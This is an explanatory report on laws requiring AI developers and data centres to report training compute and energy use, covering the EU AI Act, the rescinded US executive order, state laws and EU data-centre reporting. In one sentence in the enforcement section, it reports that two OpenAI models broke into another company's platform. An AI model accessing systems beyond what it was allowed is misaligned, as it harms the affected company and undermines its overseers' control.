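# Mandatory reporting of training compute and energy use by AI developers, and the case for delaying it

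## What is reported, and why governments ask for it

Mandatory reporting of training compute and energy use requires AI developers to tell a government how much computation, and in some places how much electricity, they used to train their models. Training is the stage at which a model learns from data, before anyone puts it to use. Separate rules require the operators of data centres, the buildings that house the computers, to report how much electricity each site uses as a whole.

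The European Union has gone furthest. Its 2024 AI Act requires developers to document both the compute and the energy used for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The United States had an order requiring compute reporting for a little over a year. Some argue that such rules should be postponed until the science is better settled.

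### The quantities

In 2020 the company OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model, on 10,000 chips in a Microsoft data centre. This training run is well documented and illustrates most of the vocabulary. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) gives the main figures, most of which OpenAI measured itself.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the GPT-3 run |
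|---|---|---|
| FLOP | One floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on a computer | One multiplication of two decimal numbers |
| FLOP per second | A rate: how fast a chip works | Each chip averaged 24.6 trillion |
| Training compute | The total number of operations in training | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Utilisation | The share of a chip's maximum speed that the run achieves | 24.6 trillion out of a possible 125 trillion FLOP per second, or about 20% |
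| Megawatt (MW) | A rate of electricity use at a given moment | About 3.6 MW: 10,000 chips at 330 watts each, plus the building's overhead |
| Megawatt-hour (MWh) | An amount of electricity: one megawatt for one hour | 3.6 MW for 14.8 days, which gives a training energy of 1,287 MWh |
| Power usage effectiveness (PUE) | A data centre's total electricity divided by what its computing equipment uses | 1.10: cooling and other overhead added 10% |

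Megawatts, which measure power, are easy to confuse with megawatt-hours, which measure energy. A "100-megawatt data centre" can draw up to 100 megawatts at any moment. It would consume 876,000 MWh if it ran at full capacity for a year, and far less if it were half-empty.

The same amount of compute can also require different amounts of energy. According to *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (Ebert, Alder and colleagues, 2024), the average data centre worldwide had a PUE of 1.58 in 2023. At that PUE, the GPT-3 run would have needed about 1,850 MWh for the same number of FLOP.

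Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. A single request takes little electricity. Google puts the median text prompt to its Gemini model at 0.24 watt-hours. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure and an estimate that ChatGPT handles 2.5 billion requests a day. At Google's rate, a little over two days of those requests would use as much energy as training GPT-3 did. The comparison mixes companies and years, so it gives only a rough sense of scale, but it shows why many researchers consider a training figure alone incomplete.

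Every reported figure also has a system boundary, which determines the equipment, runs and stages it includes. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) examined the logs of one of their own language-processing projects. Training the model once took 120 hours of chip time, while developing it took 239,942 hours across 4,789 training jobs, about 2,000 times as much. Either number could be reported as the computing the model needed. The gap also matters at commercial scale. Ebert and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that final training runs made up 5.7% of OpenAI's compute budget for 2024, and research and development 64.5%.

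### What governments want the figures for

Regulators use training compute as an early, rough sign of what a model may be able to do, and so of the harm it might cause. Heim and Koessler (2024) give the reasons in *Training Compute Thresholds*: compute correlates with capability and risk, it can be quantified, outsiders can verify it, and it is available early. A developer knows roughly how many chips it will run, and for how long, before there is a model to test.

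This is the reasoning behind compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to match the most advanced models in capability, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Training GPT-3 took about a thirtieth of that compute.

Training compute is a weak indicator of risk, as those who recommend using it acknowledge. Heim and Koessler call it an imperfect proxy and advise against using it alone to decide what safety measures a developer must take. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a model's capabilities are an imperfect guide to its risks, and compute is an even less direct one. It therefore recommends using compute as an initial filter to select models for closer scrutiny and some precautions, and using other evidence to decide whether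 a risky activity may go ahead.

Energy figures have different users, and grid planners need them most urgently. Data centres consumed 485 terawatt-hours (485 million MWh) in 2025. The central projection in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA, an intergovernmental body), is about 950 in 2030. That would still be only around 3% of world electricity demand, but the strain is local. *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) puts data centres' share of local demand at 42% in Frankfurt and nearly 80% in Dublin. Operators often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first and then fill the building gradually, so planners cannot tell the real load from the application. The IEA wants greater disclosure from technology companies for this reason.

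For climate policy, governments need the same figures plus the data centre's location. Patterson and colleagues found that the carbon emitted per unit of electricity varied five- to tenfold between data centres, even within one country and one company. Energy use in MWh is therefore necessary for estimating emissions but not sufficient.

Another reason to require reporting is public accountability, and this argument rests largely on what happens when developers don't report. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy consumption and found that 53 included the claim that a request takes 3 watt-hours, or ten times as much as a Google search. Journalists had no official figure, so they used this claim, which the paper traced to an interview remark by the chairman of Google's parent company, who had no connection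 with OpenAI, combined with a Google blog post from 2009.

### Who reports, and who gets to see it

Model-level reporting requires a developer to disclose the compute or energy used by one named model, while facility-level reporting requires a data centre operator to disclose the site's energy use, whatever runs there. Most governments that collect such data collect it at the facility level. Ebert and colleagues (2026) compared eleven jurisdictions and found that only the EU legally required energy disclosure for AI models.

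Figures for a whole facility cannot replace figures for individual models. Suppose a data centre reports using 200,000 MWh in a year. It may have used 50,000 MWh to train one large model and the rest to host websites and company databases, or it may have trained no models and used all of it to answer chatbot requests. The annual total would be the same in both cases, and the PUE could be too. A developer can also spread one training run over several sites, so that no single site's total covers the whole run. These limitations matter little to a grid operator, who needs to know the load at a particular place, but they make the site total nearly useless to a regulator applying a compute threshold.

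Governments also choose whether developers report to a regulator in confidence or publish their figures. The energy and compute figures that developers document under the AI Act go only to authorities, which must keep them confidential. Data-centre operators in the EU report to a central database, from which the Commission publishes aggregates. Confidential reporting is enough for a threshold, since only the regulator has to act on the number. It does little for accountability, because researchers and campaign groups cannot see the figures, or for customers who want to compare two models.

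Companies usually object that publishing would expose trade secrets. Ebert and colleagues (2026), who want developers to publish the energy use and location of inference, reply that a competitor could not work backwards from the total, because a model's consumption depends on so many undisclosed factors, such as its design, the software that serves it and the cooling of the building. This seems right for a single aggregate figure, but less obviously right for the detailed daily statistics that they also propose. The reply also weakens their own case for publication, because if so many factors are hidden in the total, the public can learn little from it about why one model uses more energy than another.

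Voluntary publication has not filled the gap, because the published figures cannot be compared across models. Tanner and colleagues report that some company disclosures omit training. Companies also differ, they write, in whether they give a figure for the median request or the mean, and in whether they calculate emissions from the clean power they have bought or from the grid they draw on.

### From academic estimates to legal duties

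The first estimates came from outside the large companies. In 2019, Strubell and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst ran several language models for up to a day each on one to three graphics chips and sampled the power draw. They then scaled up their measurements using the training times and hardware that the models' developers had published. Their estimates ranged from 27 kilowatt-hours for a small model to about 656,000 for a neural architecture search, an automated hunt for a better model design, by Google researchers. They estimated that the search emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes. They also asked researchers to start routinely reporting training time and computational resources.

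The press repeated the "five cars" comparison as the footprint of training AI models in general, which Strubell and colleagues had not claimed. Two years later Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google and with access to the company's records, put the search's actual consumption at 7.5 MWh and found the emissions estimate 88 times too high. The Google researchers had tested candidate designs on a small stand-in task, but outsiders reading the original paper had reasonably assumed the designs were full-size. Patterson and colleagues concluded that developers should measure and publish their own energy use because reconstructing it afterwards is very unreliable. Emissions from larger models have since passed the disputed estimate, and Meta reports 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family, more than 40 times the "five cars" figure.

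Luccioni and colleagues checked 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025. The share whose developers directly published energy or emissions data rose to a peak of 10% in 2022, then fell as the field became more commercial. By the first quarter of 2025, most notable models came with no usable information.

Legislators took up the matter as voluntary disclosure was declining. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained very little about the environment. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted amendments that would have added environmental requirements. *The European Parliament's amendments to the AI Act* (Gailhofer, Führ and Gröger, 2023) lists them article by article. Developers of high-risk systems and of foundation models (roughly, today's general-purpose models) would have had to build in the means to measure and log energy consumption over the whole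 life cycle, including inference. Developers of foundation models would also have had to reduce energy use and to identify and mitigate environmental risks.

Gailhofer and colleagues judged the measuring and logging duties feasible, with methods already established or in sight. This is early evidence that some people knew how to do the measuring in 2023, but it is limited evidence, because Gailhofer and colleagues favoured wider environmental duties and a method in sight is not yet a common standard. In the final negotiations the Parliament lost several of its amendments, including a general principle of environmental well-being and the explicit sustainability assessments. Ebert and colleagues (2024) read the final text as requiring documentation of the energy used to develop general-purpose models, but not the energy used for inference.

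The United States introduced mandatory reporting for national security reasons. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, required reports to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and on very large computing clusters. The stated purpose was to ensure safe and reliable AI, including for national defence and critical infrastructure (Federal Register, 2023). The reporting requirement covered computing power but did not mention electricity. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. Its June 2026 successor relies on voluntary review of new models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

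### Two kinds of doubt

Arguments for delaying such rules appeal to scientific uncertainty, and the word covers two separate problems.

Measurement uncertainty is doubt about how large the reported quantity is. The architecture search is an extreme case. In a more ordinary one, Patterson and colleagues compared two online calculators with their own emissions figures and found that the results ranged from about half to almost two and a half times theirs. Rules can allow for some error of this kind, as the Commission's guidelines do by accepting compute estimates within a 30% margin, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, a law firm's summary. An error of that size could decide whether the presumption applies to a model at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but not to one at 5 × 10²⁵, which would be over the EU threshold either way.

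Predictive uncertainty is doubt about what a regulator can infer from the quantity about a model's capabilities, risks or environmental harm. It would remain even if the quantity were measured perfectly. A regulator could know a model's exact training compute and still not know whether the model can help someone break into a computer network. Similarly, a regulator with an exact energy figure in MWh could not work out the emissions without knowing where and when the run took place.

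Anyone who wants to delay reporting because the figures are hard to measure has to show that present methods are too imprecise for the figures' intended use, and that waiting will make them more precise. Delaying it because the figures predict too little requires showing that even exact figures would not be worth collecting yet.

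## What model developers must report

In the EU, most developers keep their compute and energy figures on file and hand them over only if an authority requests them. A developer has to contact the European Commission without being asked only when a model crosses the AI Act's compute threshold, and it must then supply evidence about the model's compute, but not its energy use. California, New York and South Korea also use compute thresholds, but only to decide which developers their laws cover.

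### The file that EU developers must keep

Article 53 of the AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose AI models to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. They must provide it on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, an online text that includes the amendments of July 2026. Annex XI lists the minimum contents. Most of them concern the model's design, data and permitted uses, but two items in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*, another online copy of the law, cover compute and energy:

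- **Point 2(d):** the computational resources used to train the model (for example the number of FLOP), the training time, and other relevant details of the training.
- **Point 2(e):** the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model".

If the energy consumption is unknown, the developer may base its figure on the computational resources used.

This wording gives FLOP only as an example of how to express compute, and it specifies no unit, system boundary or method for energy. The whole list applies "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so a small developer can argue for giving less detail. The Commission may set a common method through a delegated act, a binding rule the law empowers it to adopt, but has put this off.

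To use the fallback, a developer also needs to know more than its compute figure: how fast its chips actually ran, how much power they drew and how much overhead the building added. In the GPT-3 run, each chip averaged 24.6 trillion operations per second, so 3.14 × 10²³ operations took about 3.5 million chip-hours. At 330 watts per chip and 10% overhead, that comes to the 1,287 MWh given earlier. A developer that used the chips' maximum speed instead would get about 250 MWh, a fifth of the correct figure. Annex XI does not specify which speed to use.

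The Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can perform, which is hard to test. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add a numerical guide. According to the law firm Steptoe, a model normally counts if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. GPT-3 used three times that amount and would qualify. Developers based outside the EU are also covered if they offer the model there.

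Under the guidelines' rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as a developer itself if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that fine-tunes it (trains it further on more specialised data) with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would not have to provide documentation. If it used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would have to provide documentation and would also have to notify the Commission, because the original was already above the systemic-risk threshold described below.

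The one-third rule eased a problem raised by Ebert and colleagues. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at its start, suggested that even minimal fine-tuning would make a company the developer of a new model. Ebert and colleagues thought this disproportionate and wanted only substantial modifications to count. But the rule also leaves some energy use undocumented. They cite Bloomz-7B, whose fine-tuning took 7,571 kilowatt-hours, about 15% as much as its original training. If an outside company did fine-tuning of that relative size, it would probably use well under a third of the original compute, and nobody would have to record the energy.

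Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk. To qualify, the developer must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish its parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. According to Steptoe, the developer also may not charge for the model. Open models are exempt because they are considered transparent already, but Ebert and colleagues object that none of the required disclosures covers energy. A developer therefore needs no energy record for an open model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but would need one if the model were closed.

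The Act separately requires developers of high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to record the computational resources they used in development, training, testing and validation. Ebert and colleagues note that this requirement omits energy use, so an authority would have to estimate it from the compute.

### The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold

Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to the capabilities of the most advanced models and to the harm they could do across society. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect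 the models against theft and report serious incidents.

White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*, another law firm's note, points out that energy consumption can contribute to such a designation, and concludes that developers have an extra reason to keep energy use low. The incentive is probably weak, because Annex XIII, which contains the criteria for designation, mentions training energy as one of several possible stand-ins for training compute, alongside cost and training time. A developer that cut its energy use without cutting its compute would stay on the same side of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

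The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The duty often arises before training has finished. *Recital 112*, an explanatory paragraph reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, attributes this to the considerable planning that training takes, including allocating compute in advance. Under the guidelines, a developer should therefore estimate the total compute before starting a large run and notify the Commission if the estimate exceeds the threshold.

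The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. For a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, that in practice means a compute figure, which is the only figure that developers must send to the regulator automatically under this part of the Act. The developer keeps the model's training energy figure on file and discloses it only on request.

A developer may argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model keeps the classification. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but Article 52 does not require it to publish how much compute each model used.

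### The Model Documentation Form

The AI Office published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply. Its transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which turns the loose wording of Annex XI into specific fields.

| Subject | What the developer enters |
|---|---|
| Training compute | A measured or estimated amount in FLOP, to at least two significant figures |
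| Compute method | A description of how the developer measured or estimated it |
| Training energy | A measured or estimated amount in MWh, to at least two significant figures |
| Energy method | A description of how the developer measured or estimated it |
| Inference compute | The FLOP needed for a sample task, with a description of the task and hardware |

Under these rules, the GPT-3 run would appear as 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP and 1.3 × 10³ MWh. Two significant figures may make the numbers look more accurate than they are. The Commission accepts a 30% margin for compute, so a developer could report 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the true amount was 2.0 or 3.0 × 10²⁵.

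Developers must describe their methods because no common method exists. The descriptions let an official see how a developer arrived at its number, but they do not make two developers' numbers comparable, since one may have metered its servers and the other may have multiplied chip-hours by the manufacturer's power rating.

A developer may enter "N/A" for training energy if it cannot make an estimate because a compute or hardware supplier has not provided critical information. It must state what kind of information is missing. Many developers rent their computers, and Ebert and colleagues point out that the AI Act does not directly bind cloud companies or data-centre operators. A developer must therefore document its energy use but has no right under the Act to demand meter readings from its supplier. The "N/A" option has drawn complaints, and it is hard to see when a developer would need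 it. A developer that knows which chips it rented, and for how long, can at least calculate an upper limit for the chips' own consumption from their published maximum power.

Developers do not have to sign the Code, but Article 53 requires those that don't to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Most developers of the most advanced models have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The Form is therefore, in practice, the closest thing to a standard for what the largest companies record.

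### Whether the energy figure includes inference

Two facts support Ebert and colleagues' view that point 2(e) of Annex XI leaves out inference. The point is in a list about "the process for the development", and the Parliament's amendment on life-cycle logging was dropped.

The item's wording, however, suggests that it covers more than training energy. Point 2(d) concerns the resources "used to train the model", while point 2(e) concerns the energy consumption "of the model". Lawmakers could have repeated "used to train" in point 2(e) if they had wanted only training energy. An explanatory note in the Model Documentation Form also treats inference as part of the model's energy consumption. The note limits what developers must enter because inference energy depends partly on factors other than the model, such as the hardware, so the Form has a field for inference compute on a sample task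 but none for inference energy in MWh.

Ebert and colleagues accept that the energy item leaves out inference, but they propose another way to have it reported. Developers must also give technical information to companies that build products on their models, and Annex XI lists "infrastructure" among the technical means needed to do so. Ebert and colleagues argue that this documentation should include the computational resources needed for inference, because a company cannot plan its infrastructure without knowing how much computing each request takes. One could then calculate the energy per request. Calculating the total would also require the number of requests, which they want the companies running AI systems to disclose, perhaps as a monthly sum.

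The argument is strongest for models that customers download and run themselves, because those customers have to buy the computing power. It is weaker for models that a developer runs on its own servers and sells access to. A company that pays OpenAI or Google per request needs to know the price and the speed, but it can build its product without knowing how many chips the model uses. Those services also account for much of the inference that Ebert and colleagues want to measure.

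No court has to choose between these readings yet, and the Commission could settle the question when it sets a common method by specifying what developers must calculate. For now, a developer that correctly fills in the Form reports its training energy and the compute for a sample inference task, but not the electricity its model uses in a year of answering requests. It also does not report water consumption. The EU collects that data from data centres but not for individual models.

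### Access, fines and dates

Because the documents are confidential, public bodies choosing between models have no right to see the energy figures in them. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, compared 39 language models for use in German public administration. They included energy consumption as a criterion and estimated it themselves.

The duties apply in stages:

- **2 August 2025:** Developers that release new general-purpose models must have the documentation, and those above the threshold must notify the Commission.
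- **2 August 2026:** The Commission can enforce these duties.
- **2 August 2027:** The duties extend to models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, as the European Commission (2025) confirms in its answers to common questions.

White & Case expected the extra two years for older models to encourage developers to release models before the first deadline. Developers replace their models quickly, so a company could release a model in July 2025 and withdraw it two years later without ever having to document its training energy.

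Shortly before the second date, Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the AI Office would enforce the documentation duty along with the other rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model directly, order changes and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the limit for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million.

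ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* shows that the same maximum applies to a developer that intentionally or negligently ignores a request for information, or answers it with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Steptoe give a lower limit of 1% of turnover for misleading information, but that limit belongs to a different article, on AI systems. As Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, points out, refusing a request is enough for a fine on its own. The Commission would not first have to prove that the developer had broken another rule.

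A fine for refusing a request is of little use if the AI Office rarely makes one. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, 高 (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Benifei complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into another company's platform. The article also lists new channels that could prompt a request. Companies that build on a model can complain about its documentation, and people who work with a developer can report violations in confidence.

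### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The official text on EUR-Lex leaves Articles 51 to 55, Annex XI and the fines in Article 101 unchanged, and keeps the August 2027 deadline for older models. Developers of general-purpose models therefore got no extra time to document compute or energy use.

The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes postponing the obligations of developers of high-risk systems as one of the regulation's main purposes. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. The duty to document computational resources takes effect on the same dates. This delays a compute-reporting rule, but it gives little support to the argument from scientific uncertainty, because the EU postponed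 all the requirements for high-risk systems together, including those on data quality and human oversight, and did not single out the compute figures as too hard to produce.

The amendments also remove one way of turning the Form's existing fields into a general rule. The original Article 56 allowed the Commission to give a code of practice "general validity" throughout the EU, which could have extended the Code beyond its signatories. The amended paragraph no longer contains that power, though the Commission can still set a method through a delegated act.

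### The short-lived federal duty in the United States

Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model, or 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Companies above the threshold had to report their training activities, security measures and safety test results. Compute mainly determined which model developers had to report, but owners of computing clusters above a separate threshold also had to disclose each cluster's total computing power, along with its location.

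The cluster threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, with network connections of more than 100 gigabits per second between the machines. Reaching that speed takes roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used chip from 2022. Such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days at full speed, or in about a month at 40% utilisation. The government would therefore have known which sites could train a model above the reporting threshold in a reasonable time, even if no one had started training one.

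In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring companies to report every quarter on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and on large clusters, including those planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent them detailed questions. The proposal kept the cluster threshold at 10²⁰ operations per second but raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. The bureau had not made the rule final when President Trump rescinded the underlying order in January 2025, and no federal duty to report training compute has replaced it.

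Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the order still showed such reporting to be administratively workable. The evidence is thin. The bureau ran a pilot survey in 2024, so some companies did answer questions, but the quarterly system never operated. Ansari also acknowledges that nobody tested how accurate or complete the reports would be if a company wanted to mislead the government. American officials showed that they could define thresholds and draft questions, but it is much less clear whether they would have received reliable answers.

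### State laws and a possible federal override

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other substantial changes. When these developers release a new frontier model, they must publish a report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports.

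Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office. The required reports do not include training compute or energy use, and the law uses compute only to determine which developers it covers.

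New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments agreed with the legislature brought it close to California's law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. An office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. As in California, coverage depends on compute, but developers do not have to report how much they used.

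California's design depends less on precise measurement than the European one. Any reasonable counting method would cover a developer that has used 5 × 10²⁶ operations and exclude one that has used 10²⁵. But California relies on each developer to determine for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. It has no equivalent of the EU notification, in which a developer shows the regulator its evidence. A company whose counting method put it just under 10²⁶ would not have to show anyone the calculation.

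Congress could suspend such laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a draft from one Republican and one Democratic House member. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". That wording appears to cover the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. If the California and New York laws were suspended, the public would lose safety plans and incident reports, but no data on compute or energy, because those laws do not collect compute figures.

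### South Korea, and the rules side by side

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI systems whose cumulative training compute exceeds a threshold. A decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and adds other conditions. Companies must also monitor safety incidents and submit the results of all this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT. As in California, compute determines who is covered, and companies report on risk management. The Act does not require them to report training energy.

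The table shows the rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Who is covered | Compute or energy figures required | Who receives them | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models, normally above 10²³ FLOP; most open-source models are exempt | Training compute, training time and energy | AI Office and national authorities, on request | In force; older models from August 2027 |
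| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Evidence that the model meets the condition, in practice its compute | Commission, within two weeks | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers of these systems, whatever the compute | Computational resources, but not energy | National authorities and the bodies that certify products | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
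| US Executive Order 14110 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; owners of clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second | Total computing power of each cluster | Federal government | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| Proposed US Commerce rule | Companies above the same compute thresholds | Quarterly notice of large training runs and clusters | Bureau of Industry and Security | Never made final |
| California | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | None | No one; safety reports go to the public and the Office of Emergency Services | In force |
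| New York | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | None | No one; safety reports go to the public and the state | From January 2027 |
| South Korea | Companies with AI systems above 10²⁶ FLOP that meet further conditions | None | No one; risk-management results go to the Ministry of Science and ICT | In force |

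## What data centres must report

In the EU, operators of all but the smallest data centres must report their electricity and water use every year. After the first round of reporting, the central database covered about a third of the EU's data centres, and the public can see only totals and averages. The United States has no general reporting requirement, so its national figures are modelled estimates. In November 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, proposed an annual survey.

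| Scheme | Sites covered | What the public sees, or would see | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU reporting duty | IT equipment of 500 kW or more | Totals and averages | In force since 2024 |
| EU rating scheme | Above 500 kW | A label for each site, graded A to G | Commission adopted it in September 2026; first labels due in 2027 |
| EIA survey (Form EIA-872) | 1 MW or more | National statistics | Proposed |
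| Barragán and Beyer bill | AI sites above 50 MW | Each site's report, minus confidential business information | Before Congress |

### What EU operators report

The duty to report comes from the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details. The duty applies to data centres whose servers, storage and network equipment have a combined rated power of at least 500 kilowatts (kW). That threshold is low for AI, since the equipment in the GPT-3 training run drew about 3,300 kW.

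Operators had to send their first figures by 15 September 2024, and since 2025 the deadline has been 15 May. Each report covers the previous calendar year, and an operator with several sites files one for each. Whoever manages the data centre must report. An AI developer that rents servers or floor space does not have to file, though the operator may ask it for data.

Operators identify the site and its owner, then report 24 indicators.

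| Subject | Main indicators |
|---|---|
| Size | Rated power of the IT equipment, floor area |
| Energy | Total consumption, consumption of the IT equipment, energy from back-up generators |
| Water | Total water and drinking water |
| Cooling and heat | Temperature settings, refrigerants, waste heat that others reuse |
| Renewable energy | Certificates, purchase contracts, generation on site |
| Grid services | Help in balancing the grid, such as moving demand away from peak hours |
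| Computing | Server capacity, storage capacity, data traffic |

The database then calculates four ratios: PUE, water use per unit of IT energy, the share of energy reused as heat, and the renewable share. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), a study by the consultancy EY and two research institutes, gives figures for Germany. The average reporting site there used 14,085 MWh in total and 10,485 MWh for its IT equipment, which gives a PUE of 1.34. It counted 12,398 MWh as renewable, which gives a renewable share of 88%.

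The 88% mainly reflects certificates that operators bought. These certificates, called guarantees of origin, can be bought separately from the electricity itself, and they accounted for 12,108 MWh of the renewable energy. Contracts with generators accounted for 282 MWh and on-site equipment for 7 MWh.

The regulation also requires operators to measure total energy where the supply enters the site, and IT energy at the uninterruptible power supply, the battery system that feeds the servers. They must follow a European standard or an equivalent, and keep records of their meters and measuring points for ten years. The EU therefore had a common method for measuring whole sites before reporting began, but it still has none for measuring the energy use of a single model.

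None of the 24 indicators separates AI from other computing. Server capacity comes closest, because a site full of AI chips should report an unusually high figure. But the indicator relies on a performance rating for conventional servers, and EY and its partners found that the reported figures may have left out the performance of servers built around graphics chips, which do most AI work.

### How many sites have reported

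By 20 June 2025, 770 data centres had reported for the first round, or 35% of an estimated 2,199 in the EU. The Irish Examiner's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll* gives a similar figure, 36% of eligible sites.

The Commission's 35% divides the 770 data centres that reported by an estimated 2,199 data centres of all sizes, so it doesn't really measure compliance. The 770 include sites below the EU's 500 kW threshold, partly because German law requires reports from 300 kW upwards, and only 608 reported a capacity above 500 kW. The estimate of 2,199 relies heavily on an online directory that operators join voluntarily, and no national government could supply a full count. EY and its partners could not establish how many of the 2,199 exceed 500 kW. The compliance rate was 28% if all of them do and 55% if half do.

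Participation varied widely between countries.

| Country | Estimated data centres | Sites that reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia | 173 | 0 | 0% |

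Estonia reported ranges instead of exact numbers, so the study left out its three sites. The low Irish figure matters more, because data centres strain Dublin's grid.

Most of the study's explanations for the gaps are administrative. Germany and the Netherlands sent their data late, Ireland struggled to set up a collection system, and some operators had trouble uploading their files. Colocation sites, where customers install their own servers in a shared building, had a more substantial problem because the operator may not have access to its customers' data or may have promised to keep it confidential. These sites made up 54% of the data centres that reported.

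Penalties do not seem to have influenced reporting much. The Green Web Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for a greener internet, wrote after the study came out that it knew of no consequences for failing to report.

Measuring electricity was not the main obstacle. Of the sites that reported, 97% gave their total energy consumption and 96% their IT energy, while 73% gave the temperature of their waste heat. Sites that did not report may have worse metering, and the percentages measure only how many sites filled in each field, not whether their figures were correct.

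### What the gaps do to the totals

The reporting sites used an average of 19,806 MWh each, or about 15 terawatt-hours (TWh) in total across the roughly 746 sites with a valid figure in the first round. If the missing sites used as much on average, the true total would be about 42 TWh.

That assumption is hard to defend. The median site used 7,981 MWh, well under half the average, so a small number of very large sites account for much of the total. Only 55 of the reporting sites had more than 10 MW of IT equipment. The true figure could be well above 42 TWh if even a few large campuses are missing from the data, but would be lower if the missing sites are mostly server rooms.

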